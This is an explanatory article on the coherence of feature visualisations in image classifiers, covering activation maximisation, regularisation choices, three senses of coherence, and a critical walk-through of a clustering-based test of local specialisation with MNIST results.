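# Coherence of Feature Visualisations Across Neural Network Architectures and Datasets

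## What a feature visualisation is and what it means for one to be coherent

A feature visualisation is an image synthesised to excite a chosen part of a trained neural network. Researchers make them mostly for networks that classify pictures. Such a network has anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what any one part responds to. A picture is easier to interpret, so if the one for a particular neuron is full of dog fur, the obvious guess is that the neuron responds to dog fur.

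The guess can be wrong. The neuron may also respond to other things, photographs of fur may barely activate it, or the picture may look tidy because of the method that produced it. How often these problems occur may depend on the network's design and training images.

### Neurons, layers and channels

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the total, usually ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and a function called softmax turns that layer's raw totals, the logits, into probabilities that sum to one.

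A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of the input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which examines a photograph classifier named InceptionV1, reports that each neuron is evaluated hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. The whole grid of results from one set of weights is a channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, use "neuron" for a single position in the grid, but Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for the entire channel. The second convention makes different networks easier to compare. Under it, a neuron is one unit of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer.

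### The networks and the datasets

The simplest design is the fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so the network would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every training image in the same way.

The architecture of a convolutional neural network (CNN) takes into account which pixels are near each other. Each neuron applies the same weights to small patches across the image, so a pattern activates the same neuron wherever it appears. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grid of activations.

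VGG, which Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman introduced in 2014, is a deep CNN with a single stack of small-filter convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected layers. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, and VGG-19 has 19. InceptionV1, from the same year, applies filters of several sizes in parallel branches. A residual network (ResNet) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output through a "skip connection", which makes it possible to train much deeper networks. The vision transformer (ViT) mostly does without convolution. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses an operation called attention to update each vector with information from all the others.

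Three datasets recur. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them as 224 by 224 pixel inputs. An MNIST image is 784 numbers and an ImageNet input is about 150,000, and synthesising an image means searching a space with that many dimensions.

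### Activation maximisation, step by step

The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. They turned this round, holding the weights fixed and changing the image. Writing h(x) for the activation of the chosen neuron on image x, they looked for

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

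The condition fixes the image's norm, or overall size. Without it, the search could increase many neurons' activations without limit by scaling up the pixel values. The problem has an exact solution for a neuron in the first layer, where the total is w·x plus a constant and w is the neuron's weights. Among all images of norm ρ, w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w, so the visualisation is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the weights scaled to norm ρ.

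Deeper layers have no such formula, and the search proceeds by small steps. Erhan and colleagues began with noise, drawing each pixel at random between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction and rate at which changing it would raise the activation, and moved the image a little way along it:

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. They then rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset and repeated until the activation stopped rising by much. The procedure finds a local peak, with no promise that a higher one does not exist elsewhere. The recipe has lasted. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it, noise start included, to a network that counts bacterial colonies.

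Since the pattern found might depend on the starting noise, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each neuron. On MNIST and on 12 by 12 pixel photograph patches, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. On 20 by 20 pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single optimum, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the images. Convergence therefore depended on the data even in the earliest paper on the method, though its networks were trained without labels and were small by later standards.

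A visualisation can maximise something other than the activation of a single neuron. For a channel, Olah and colleagues maximise the activation over the whole grid. For a class, they prefer to maximise the logit rather than the softmax probability, because the search can raise the probability by suppressing other classes without adding anything that belongs to the class itself. For a group of neurons, Hod and colleagues maximise the sum of the absolute activations before ReLU, so that a strongly negative response counts as much as a strongly positive one.

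### Constraints, and how they tidy the picture

Without added constraints, the method mostly produces static on a modern photograph classifier. Olah and colleagues describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns that nonetheless activate the network strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The patterns seem to come partly from layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard artefacts in the gradient. Researchers therefore add constraints, each of which also affects how the image looks.

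One family of methods suppresses fine detail, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. This removes static, but also sharp edges and fine texture that the neuron may respond to. The visualisation of a neuron tuned to a fine mesh could then show soft blobs instead.

Another family of methods moves the image during optimisation. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted it at random by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Only patterns that still activate the neuron after these movements build up in the image. This restriction is reasonable because a cat moved three pixels to the left is still a cat. But if part of the neuron's response depends on exact pixel positions, the finished image will not show this.

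They also changed the coordinates of the search to the waves that compose the image (its Fourier transform), scaled so that coarse and fine waves carry equal energy. This makes fine patterns build up more slowly. They could not tell for certain whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother peaks.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, went further because the older method failed on residual networks and vision transformers (ViTs). The images it produced for a ViT had far more energy in high-frequency waves than ImageNet photographs have, a problem they did not observe with VGG. Their method fixes the strength of every wave at the ImageNet average and lets the search change only the waves' positions. Every image therefore has the same balance of coarse and fine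 detail as an average ImageNet photograph, whichever neuron it is for, so that balance is not evidence about the neuron.

The strongest constraint is a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. The search then runs over the generator's inputs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, from 2016, describes the results as images that "look almost real". Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both point out that nobody can separate what came from the network under study from what came from the generator. For example, a neuron that responds to a patch of orange fur might be visualised as a complete, well-lit fox.

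*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do on a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a hidden neuron, the references are the patches of training images that excite it most. The resulting pictures are easier to recognise, but they resemble those patches partly because the method matches them to the patches, so it would be circular to count that part of the resemblance as a finding.

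Showing only one picture adds a further bias. Erhan and colleagues kept only the best result from their nine starts. Olah and colleagues give a case where a single image, with two eyes and downward curves, suggests that a neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they added a term that rewards differences between several images, some of the images had no eyes, and the element they shared was fur texture. Real images that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon with about the right colour and texture. Because the extra term rewards difference, it can also bring in unrelated objects.

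Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay with the same title as the 2017 article, argues that researchers have kept the adjustments that made pictures more intelligible to people and dropped the others. On this view, the method brings out a neuron's most intelligible side, and intelligible pictures cannot confirm that networks learn intelligible features. The argument seems right, but the pictures still have some value, because a constraint cannot easily explain why one neuron yields fur and its neighbour yields wheels under identical settings. Since the settings affect how intelligible the pictures are, a comparison between networks needs the same settings throughout, which is hard to arrange when those that work for VGG produce static on a ViT. Even Hod and colleagues, who used no explicit penalty on the image, applied shifts and scaling to their smaller networks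 and a fuller set of transformations to those trained on ImageNet.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, formalise the compromise between exciting a neuron and keeping the images natural. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the neuron's activation on image x. They seek the distribution q that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p while reaching a required average activation. The solution is q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x)). At β = 0, q produces ordinary images that reveal nothing about the neuron. As β grows, the images excite the neuron more and look less natural.

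### Three questions in one word

When someone calls a visualisation coherent, they may be answering any of three questions.

Group coherence means that several neurons respond to the same feature of the input. Hod and colleagues use "coherence" in this sense. Input coherence means that one neuron's top images, the real images in a dataset that excite it most, form a single cluster of similar images. Faithfulness means that the synthetic picture shows what makes real images excite the neuron. These senses still appear side by side in current work. *NeuronEye* (2026) describes the image patches that excite single neurons as "semantically coherent" and, in the same sentence, sorts the neurons into clusters.

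Four imaginary neurons are enough to distinguish the questions. Neurons A and B have nearly identical weights, and both respond to cat faces and car bodies. C responds only to dog faces, and D only to printed text.

Suppose a researcher groups A with B and visualises A with no constraints. Whatever excites A also excites B, so the group is coherent. But A's top images fall into two heaps, cats and cars, and its picture is static that resembles neither. Only group coherence holds. (Hod and colleagues grant that their clustering will probably put such near-copies together, and they give evidence that copies do not account for all of their results.)

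The researcher could also group C with D and visualise C, again with no constraints. Input coherence holds because C's top images are all dog faces, but C and D have nothing in common, and the picture again looks like static.

Finally, suppose the group is A and D, and the researcher makes several varied pictures for A, some with a cat's face and some with the body of a car. These pictures are faithful, but A's top images still form two clusters, and A and D respond to different things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron much like A in InceptionV1. It responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. For such a neuron, a single tidy picture of a cat would be more misleading than a mixed set of pictures.

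Faithfulness also differs from strength of response. Zhou and colleagues call a picture faithful if it strongly activates the target, which is a weaker requirement. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a model that predicts brain activity. An optimised image activated the model's face-responsive area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did, but the paper warns against concluding that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that a neuron's visualisation had nothing to do with the photographs that activate it.

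### Clusters of neurons and clusters of images

The word "cluster" is as ambiguous as "coherent". Hod and colleagues represent a network as a graph whose nodes are neurons, linked either by the weights between them or by the correlations between their activations. Spectral clustering divides the graph into parts with strong links inside and weak links between them, and the researchers then split each part by layer. They call the resulting groups "true subclusters", which consist of neurons, not images. Only the version based on activations uses images, and it needs real ones to measure the correlations.

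*Activation Atlases* groups a layer's responses to images. It passes a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, records the layer's activations at one random position in each, and arranges them on a plane with similar activations close together. It then divides the plane into a grid and makes one visualisation of the average activations in each cell. The same neurons contribute to all the cells.

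Hod and colleagues compare true subclusters with random groups of neurons, and one of their measures is how strongly a single synthetic image can excite the whole group. A high value suggests that the neurons have something in common. The measure uses no photographs, so a test against true subclusters does not by itself compare a visualisation with clusters of real images. To make that comparison, a researcher would have to take the real images that most excite a neuron, cluster them by similarity, and check whether the visualisation resembles one cluster, several or none.

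## How a group of neurons is tested against random groups

Hod and colleagues investigated whether an ordinary image classifier, which nobody designed in separate parts, still divides its work among groups of neurons. They call this local specialisation. A group is specialised if it performs a comprehensible part of the overall task, such as detecting wheels in a network that classifies vehicles. Looking for such groups by hand is slow, so they wanted quantities that a program can compute for every group in a network.

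The method is based on an idealised network in which every sub-task is necessary for good performance and only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Each group would be important, meaning that removing it would damage the network's accuracy. It would also be coherent, because its neurons would all tend to respond to the features that matter for its sub-task. Real networks don't fully match this ideal, so the method measures whether their groups come closer to it than random groups do.

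Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), presents the same method and adds a motive for it. If a network works somewhat like a computer program with subroutines, researchers might be able to understand it one part at a time, but only if the parts operate independently enough.

### From a network to a graph

The groups must be chosen without using the visualisations, or the test would be circular. Hod and colleagues get them from a graph in which each node is a neuron, using a procedure that extends the one in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021). For a fully connected network, the nodes include the input pixels and the output neurons. For a convolutional network, the nodes are only the channels of the convolutional layers, which leaves out the input, the output and any fully connected layers at the end.

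One version of the graph uses the network's weights. A weight of −0.3 between two neurons gives an edge of strength 0.3. Two channels are connected by a small grid of weights, so the edge is the sum of the absolute values in the grid (its L1 norm). A 3 by 3 grid in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 gives an edge of 0.9. In networks with batch normalisation, a step between layers that rescales each channel's activations, the researchers multiply the weights by the same factor.

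Weights connect only neighbouring layers, so two neurons in the same layer never share an edge in the weight graph. When they end up in the same cluster, it is because both connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before and after.

The other version uses correlations. The researchers pass a validation set of real images through the network and record every neuron's activation before ReLU, because they expect the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is present. For a channel, they add up the absolute activations over all positions in the grid. They then compute the Spearman correlation for each pair of neurons, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, and use its square as the edge weight. The correlation is 1 if ranking the images by activation gives the same order for both neurons, even if the relation between the two sets of activations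 is curved.

Taking absolute values and squares discards the sign of the correlation, so a pair of neurons with correlation −0.9 gets the same edge weight, 0.81, as a pair with correlation 0.9.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* distinguishes two ways in which neurons can be similar. They are similar "upstream" if they respond alike to changes in the input, and "downstream" if changes in their activations have similar effects on the output. The correlation graph reflects only upstream similarity. The weight graph mixes the two, since a neuron's edges connect it to both the layer before it and the layer after it.

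### Cutting the graph into groups

The clustering looks for a division of the graph into parts X₁, …, Xₖ that has a low normalised cut:

n-cut = ½ Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave part i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over the neurons in the part, of the strengths of all their edges. A low value means that little of each part's connection strength leads out of it. (Filan and colleagues omit the factor ½, which makes no difference to which division is best.)

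Four neurons in a chain might have an edge of weight 9 between A and B, an edge of weight 1 between B and C, and an edge of weight 9 between C and D. Cutting the chain in the middle severs only the weak edge. Each half has volume 9 + 10 = 19, so the n-cut is ½(1/19 + 1/19), or about 0.05. Splitting off A severs an edge of weight 9. A has volume 9 and the others have volume 29, so the n-cut is ½(9/9 + 9/29), or about 0.66. Dividing by volume penalises cutting off a neuron that has just one weak edge. The cut severs little weight, but that weight is the neuron's entire volume, so its ratio is 1, the highest possible. Without the division, the smallest cuts would often split off single neurons.

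Finding the best division is NP-hard and impractical for a large graph, so spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), that have the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, which gives each neuron k coordinates. If the graph consisted of k separate pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have identical coordinates. In a real network the pieces are connected, so their coordinates are only close together, and the k-means algorithm uses them to group the neurons into k clusters.

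Hod and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, to 16 for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to 32 for those trained on ImageNet. When they repeated part of the work with 8 and 12 clusters, they reached mostly the same conclusions.

Network-wide clustering applies the algorithm to one graph of all the layers. Layer-wise clustering applies it to a separate graph for each layer and its immediate neighbours, and divides that layer into as many clusters as network-wide clustering found in it. Combining these two methods with the two kinds of edge gives four partitionings of every network.

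A network-wide cluster can contain neurons from an early layer that responds to edges and a late layer that responds to whole objects, so the researchers split the clusters by layer to obtain the true subclusters. They discard a subcluster if it has only one neuron or contains the entire layer, because there is no sensible random group to compare it with.

Spectral clustering returns k clusters from any graph, even one with no meaningful structure. Filan and colleagues tested for structure by randomly shuffling each layer's weights and clustering again. A trained network counts as clusterable, relative to its own weights, if its n-cut is lower than those of the shuffled versions. Large networks trained on ImageNet were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually were not clearly more clusterable than their shuffles unless training also included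 pruning, which removes weak weights. Hod and colleagues list weight decay and dropout, but not pruning, in the training recipe for their CIFAR-10 networks, so those weight graphs may have little structure for the algorithm to find.

Clusterability alone does not show what the clusters do. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) combines the two tests in one procedure, which measures both how cleanly the graph divides and how specialised the clusters are.

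*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) lists several later alternatives to spectral clustering for finding modules. One of them searches for the best ordering of the neurons in a layer by swapping them, which takes so much computation that its developers do it only at intervals during training. A different algorithm could find different groups in the same network, so coherent groups might exist even if the spectral ones gave a poor result.

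### The random groups

For each true subcluster, the researchers draw 19 random subclusters with the same number of neurons from the same layer. For example, they compare a subcluster of 12 neurons in layer 3 with 19 random sets of 12 neurons from layer 3. The size and layer must match because larger groups have higher total activations and typical activations differ between layers.

A large subcluster is harder to distinguish from random groups. If it contains 32 of a layer's 64 neurons, a random set of 32 from the same layer will share about 16 neurons with it, which limits how much the two groups can differ on any measure. A small subcluster in a wide layer shares almost no neurons with the random groups.

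The restrictions control only for layer and size, so the neurons in the true subcluster may simply be more active than their neighbours.

### Three measures of coherence

The visualisation score comes directly from making the picture, which for a group c means searching for the image x that maximises

Σ |aᵢ(x)|, summed over the neurons i in c,

where aᵢ(x) is a neuron's activation before ReLU. The score is the value of the sum that the search reaches. A high score suggests that the neurons detect related features, because if each needed a different image, any single image would be a compromise and the sum would stay lower.

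For a convolutional layer, the sum also includes every position in each channel's grid. A texture that fills the image can therefore give a higher score than a single object in the middle, even if the channel responds equally strongly to both wherever they occur.

The search runs for 100 steps, compared with the 2,560 used by Olah and colleagues. It uses the software package Lucid and Adam, a gradient method that adjusts the step size for each pixel. Stopping early gives a score below the true maximum, but this happens for the random subclusters too, so it could bias the comparison only if the search approached its maximum faster for one kind of group. Lucid requires colour images, so the researchers trained their MNIST networks on digits with the grey image repeated in all three colour channels.

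Softmax entropy uses the finished picture in another way. The researchers feed it back into the network and look at the predicted class probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

With ten classes, the entropy is highest, at 2.30, when all are equally likely. If one class has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50. Low entropy suggests that the group is coherent with respect to class, meaning that whatever excites its neurons together is also associated with one label.

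A group can be coherent without being related to any class. Neurons that all respond to vertical stripes would have a high visualisation score, but stripes occur on zebras, shirts and fences, so the network might spread its prediction over many labels. Entropy also falls when the logits grow in proportion, even though the ranking of the classes stays the same. With two classes, logits of 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.58, while logits of 2 and 0 give 0.37. A synthetic image can drive activations well outside their usual range, so low entropy may partly reflect how strongly the image activates the network.

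The remaining measure, the class range, is based on accuracy rather than visualisations. The researchers remove a group by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero, and record how far accuracy falls on the test images of each class. The class range is the largest fall minus the smallest. If accuracy falls most on images of the digit 4, by 30 percentage points, and least on images of the digit 1, by 2 points, the range is 28 points. If it falls by 15 points on every class, the range is zero. A wide range suggests that the group matters more for some classes than for others.

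Class range uses real images, which is an advantage, but it depends on importance as well as coherence. When a group whose neurons all respond to one class is removed, other neurons may make up for the loss. If no class's accuracy changes by more than 1 point, the group's range cannot be above 2. The researchers measure importance separately, as the fall in accuracy over the whole test set.

### From percentiles to a Fisher statistic

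A raw score is hard to interpret because it depends on the layer and the size of the group. The true subcluster's rank among its 19 controls is easier to interpret, and there are 20 possible ranks. The researchers convert the rank to a percentile and centre it, so the possible values are 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on up to 0.975. Lower values always mean greater coherence, from 0.025 for a subcluster more coherent than all its controls to 0.975 for one less coherent than all of them. The percentile depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

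The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles p₁, …, pₙ of all n subclusters in a network:

F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ.

If the clustering were no better than chance, all 20 values of p would be equally likely and −log p would average 0.98, compared with 1 on a continuous scale. This difference makes the test slightly conservative.

The logarithm gives low percentiles far more influence than high ones. At a percentile of 0.025, −log p is 3.69, and at 0.975 it is 0.025. If a network has four subclusters, two more coherent than all their controls and two less coherent than all of theirs, the statistic is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.025 + 0.025)/4, or about 1.86. That is well above 0.98, even though half the subclusters have the worst possible percentile.

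A few invented patterns for a network with eight subclusters show how the statistic behaves.

| Result for the eight subclusters | Fisher statistic |
|---|---|
| All eight lose to all 19 controls | 0.03 |
| All eight rank in the middle | 0.69 |
| Each beats 15 of its 19 controls | 1.49 |
| Four beat all their controls, four lose to all | 1.86 |
| All eight beat all their controls | 3.69 |

A network whose subclusters all rank above most of their controls thus gets a lower value than one whose subclusters are split between the best and worst ranks. If every subcluster ranks exactly in the middle of its controls, the value is below chance, because random ranks would include some extremes.

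Filan acknowledges that a U-shaped distribution of percentiles can raise the statistic. Hod and colleagues still count this as a positive result because the clustering has found some coherent groups. That is fair if the aim is to pick out groups for closer study, but a high Fisher statistic does not show that the typical cluster in the network is coherent.

### The p values and their correction

To judge whether a Fisher statistic could have arisen by chance, the researchers multiply it by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The p value is the probability of a result at least as high if the clustering were no better than random. For the four subclusters split between the extremes, the p value is about 0.06. For eight subclusters with the same split, the statistic is still 1.86, but the p value falls to about 0.02 because the same pattern is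 less likely to arise by chance in a larger number of groups. For the network in which each of the eight subclusters beats 15 controls, the p value is about 0.09.

This calculation treats the subclusters as independent, which is not entirely true because the subclusters in one layer divide up a fixed set of neurons. If one subcluster contains the most active neurons, none of the others can include them.

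Small differences in training can change a network, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10 the researchers trained five networks of each design and averaged their Fisher statistics and their p values. Because an average of p values is not a p value, they used the Bates distribution to work out how likely such an average would be by chance. If chance alone were at work, the p values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of five would usually be near 0.5. The probability of an average of 0.2 or lower would be about 0.008. The researchers chose this method because a single very low p value affects it less than it affects Fisher's method.

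The ImageNet analysis used one pretrained network of each architecture. A very small p value is strong evidence about that network's subclusters, but another training run might have produced different subclusters.

They also ran many tests, across four partitionings, several networks and several measures, so some results would fall below 0.05 by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It puts the m p values in ascending order and compares the j-th with j × 0.05/m. The largest p value at or below its own limit becomes the cut-off, and everything up to it passes. For example, four tests with p values of 0.001, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200 have limits of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The largest p value within its limit is 0.030, so the first three results pass.

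The cut-off in the actual data was 0.025. Of the 80 tests, 40 passed, but 19 of those tested importance rather than coherence. The procedure, as the paper describes it, relies on independent experiments. Four partitionings of the same network are unlikely to be independent, so the stated false discovery rate of 5 per cent is probably best treated as approximate.

### The size of the difference

Percentiles show which group is ahead and not by how much. If the random groups all have nearly the same score, a subcluster can beat all 19 with a lead of 1 per cent. The effect measure covers the size of the lead. For each subcluster the researchers compute

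2x/(x + m),

where x is its own value and m is the mean of its 19 controls, and then average over the subclusters. The result lies between 0 and 2, and 1 means no difference. They avoid the simpler ratio x/m because m can be zero.

If a single subcluster has an effect measure of e, the ratio of its value x to its controls' mean m is e/(2 − e). An effect measure of 1.05 therefore means that the true subcluster's value is about 1.1 times the controls' mean (1.05/0.95). When the difference is small, the percentage difference between x and m is about twice that between e and 1. A subcluster with double the mean of its controls gets 1.33, and one with half the mean gets 0.67. These two effect measures average to 1, whereas the ratios 2 and 0.5 would average to 1.25. Values above 1 favour the true subclusters for the visualisation score and the class range, while values below 1 favour them for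 softmax entropy.

The two statistics can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two subclusters score 1.2 times the mean of their controls, two score 0.6 times the mean, and the controls vary so little that all four scores fall outside their range. The Fisher statistic is 1.86, as before. The effect measure is 1.09 for each of the first two subclusters and 0.75 for each of the others, which gives an average of 0.92. Some subclusters are therefore unusually coherent even though the average subcluster is less coherent than a random group.

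### Scale can pass for coherence

The test compares visualisation scores fairly between groups of equal size in the same layer. It cannot correct for anything else that raises the score, which depends on how active the neurons are as well as on whether they respond to the same thing.

A simple example, not from the paper, shows the problem. Suppose the neurons are linear, with no bias or ReLU, so each one's activation is w·x, the dot product of its weights and the image. Suppose also that the search is restricted to images of length 1.

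Four neurons with the same weight vector w, of length 1, all respond most to the same image, the one that points along w. Each neuron then has an activation of 1, and the group's score is 4, which means perfect coherence.

Now suppose the four sets of weights still have length 1 but are perpendicular to one another, so the neurons respond to four unrelated patterns. The best single image contains each pattern at strength ½ (since four times ½² is 1). Every neuron has an activation of ½ and the group scores 2, so the measure works as intended so far.

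Doubling the weights of these four perpendicular neurons leaves the best image unchanged but raises every activation to 1 and the score to 4. The group then scores as high as four identical neurons, even though its neurons have nothing in common.

Similarly, for a larger group of n linear neurons with weight vectors of length a, the score lies between a√n, when the vectors are all perpendicular, and na, when they all lie along one line. In a group of 16, complete coherence gives a score 4 times that of perpendicular vectors, and making the vectors four times as long has the same effect.

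The scale of a hidden neuron is partly arbitrary. Filan points out that multiplying everything entering a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. If all the neurons of a true subcluster were rescaled this way by a factor of 10, its visualisation score would rise tenfold and probably overtake those of most of its random controls, even though the image that maximises the score and the patterns each neuron responds to would stay the same. Filan was discussing how to train networks to be clusterable, and he kept the length of each neuron's incoming weights fixed to prevent such rescaling. Hod and colleagues describe no comparable adjustment to the activations summed in the score. Batch normalisation, in networks that have it, would even out the activations only up to a learned factor for each channel.

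The objection shows that a high score need not mean coherence, but not that scale produced the high scores in the experiments. That would require the clustering to sort neurons by scale. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number leaves its ranks unchanged, so it has no direct effect on the correlation graph. It does change the neuron's edges in the weight graph, so clusters there could form partly by scale. Some clusters would then contain the most active neurons in a layer and others the least active. Their percentiles would pile up at both extremes, a pattern that scores well on the Fisher statistic. An effect measure well above 1 would be harder to explain this way, because the most active and least active clusters would tend to offset each other.

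A fairer score would divide each neuron's activation by the highest value that an image optimised for that neuron alone can produce. The identical neurons in the example would then score 4 and the perpendicular ones 2, whatever the lengths of their weight vectors.

### Opposite responses and shared data

Because the score counts strong negative responses as much as positive ones, an image might also score highly by exciting half a group and suppressing the other half. Hod and colleagues accept this, and elsewhere they describe two neurons that always move in opposite directions as highly coherent. Such neurons do both carry information about the same feature, but someone who concludes from the image that every neuron in the group detects what it shows would be wrong about half of them.

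For groups based on correlations, the test also overlaps with how the groups are formed. The clustering collects neurons whose activations before ReLU rise and fall together, ignoring sign. The score then measures whether one image can produce large activations before ReLU in all of them, again ignoring sign. This overlap makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the correlations come from real images and the search can produce images very unlike any in the dataset.

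Groups based on weights give a more independent test because the clustering doesn't use activations. Shared connections also don't guarantee a high score. Suppose two linear neurons take input from the same two pixels, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with (1, −1). Their absolute weights are identical, so their input connections look the same in the graph. But their weight vectors are perpendicular, and one neuron responds to overall brightness while the other responds to the contrast between the pixels. If the graph groups many pairs like this, the score will be lower. A high score from weight-based groups is therefore better evidence than an equally high one from correlation-based groups, apart from the problem of scale. Near-copies of a neuron could still explain a high score for either kind of group, which the researchers address with extra experiments on VGG networks.

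The visualisation score uses no real images, so a group could score highly because some pattern unlike any photograph excites all its neurons, even if the photographs that most excite each neuron have nothing in common. Calculating the sum for each image in a set of real images and taking the highest value would show whether any of them excites the group nearly as much as the synthetic image does. However, the photograph that most excites the group could still be a poor guide to what excites each neuron separately.

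Hod and colleagues acknowledge that importance and coherence may not reliably track specialisation that a person could understand. The method does not identify the sub-task that a group performs or how groups relate to one another, and it does not show how to build more modular networks. They recommend using it to screen networks for specialised groups and decide which ones deserve a closer look.

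## Fully connected and convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits

The smallest networks that Hod and colleagues tested were an MLP and a CNN trained on MNIST. The MLP has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The CNN has three convolutional layers, each with 64 channels and 3 by 3 filters, with max pooling after the second and third. These are followed by a fully connected layer of 128 neurons, which Hod and colleagues excluded from the clustering. Test accuracy was 97.6 to 98.2 per cent for the five MLPs and 99.1 to 99.4 per cent for the five CNNs.

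### The visualisation scores

The table gives the results for each way of grouping the neurons, with p values in brackets and standard errors after the ± sign. Coherent groups have an effect measure above 1 for the score and below 1 for entropy.

| Network and grouping | Score: Fisher (p) | Score: effect | Entropy: Fisher (p) | Entropy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, weights, network-wide | 1.32 (0.001) | 1.003 ± 0.004 | 0.92 (0.71) | 1.105 ± 0.021 |
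| MLP, weights, layer-wise | 1.21 (0.002) | 1.024 ± 0.004 | 1.23 (0.023) | 0.931 ± 0.016 |
| MLP, correlations, network-wide | 1.34 (<0.001) | 1.020 ± 0.003 | 1.15 (0.025) | 0.997 ± 0.013 |
| MLP, correlations, layer-wise | 1.36 (<0.001) | 1.026 ± 0.003 | 1.12 (0.013) | 1.011 ± 0.012 |
| CNN, weights, network-wide | 1.10 (0.082) | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 0.93 (0.86) | 1.026 ± 0.008 |
| CNN, weights, layer-wise | 1.02 (0.34) | 1.004 ± 0.003 | 0.99 (0.52) | 1.007 ± 0.007 |
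| CNN, correlations, network-wide | 1.09 (0.27) | 0.933 ± 0.006 | 0.90 (0.83) | 1.025 ± 0.011 |
| CNN, correlations, layer-wise | 1.05 (0.22) | 0.925 ± 0.005 | 0.98 (0.67) | 0.970 ± 0.010 |

In the MLP, the visualisation score passed the significance test for all four groupings, but the differences were small. The largest effect measure, 1.026, means that the true subclusters scored about 5 per cent higher than their controls.

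The network-wide groups based on weights had no measurable lead over their controls on average, despite a Fisher statistic of 1.32. Some groups must have ranked well above their controls and others far enough below to cancel the gain. Clustering that sorted neurons by scale would give the same pattern. The layer-wise groups based on weights are better evidence because they led by about 5 per cent on average and were clustered without using activations.

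No grouping passed in the CNN. The correlation-based groups scored about 13 or 14 per cent below random groups on average, and their effect measures are more than ten standard errors below 1. The p values do not show this deficit because the test is one-sided and detects only groups that are more coherent than chance. However, the Fisher statistics were slightly above 0.98 and would have been far lower if every group had scored below its controls, so some of the correlation-based groups probably scored well.

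Hod and colleagues nevertheless describe the visualisation-score results across their networks as "reliably significant", with effect measures "reliably above 1". Filan likewise calls the subclusters "reliably coherent" by this measure. These descriptions are fair for the MLP, apart from the one grouping with no average lead, but wrong for the CNN, where only one effect measure is above 1, and only by 0.004. In a later workshop paper, Casper and colleagues claim that image classifiers are "often" locally specialised, which leaves room for exceptions.

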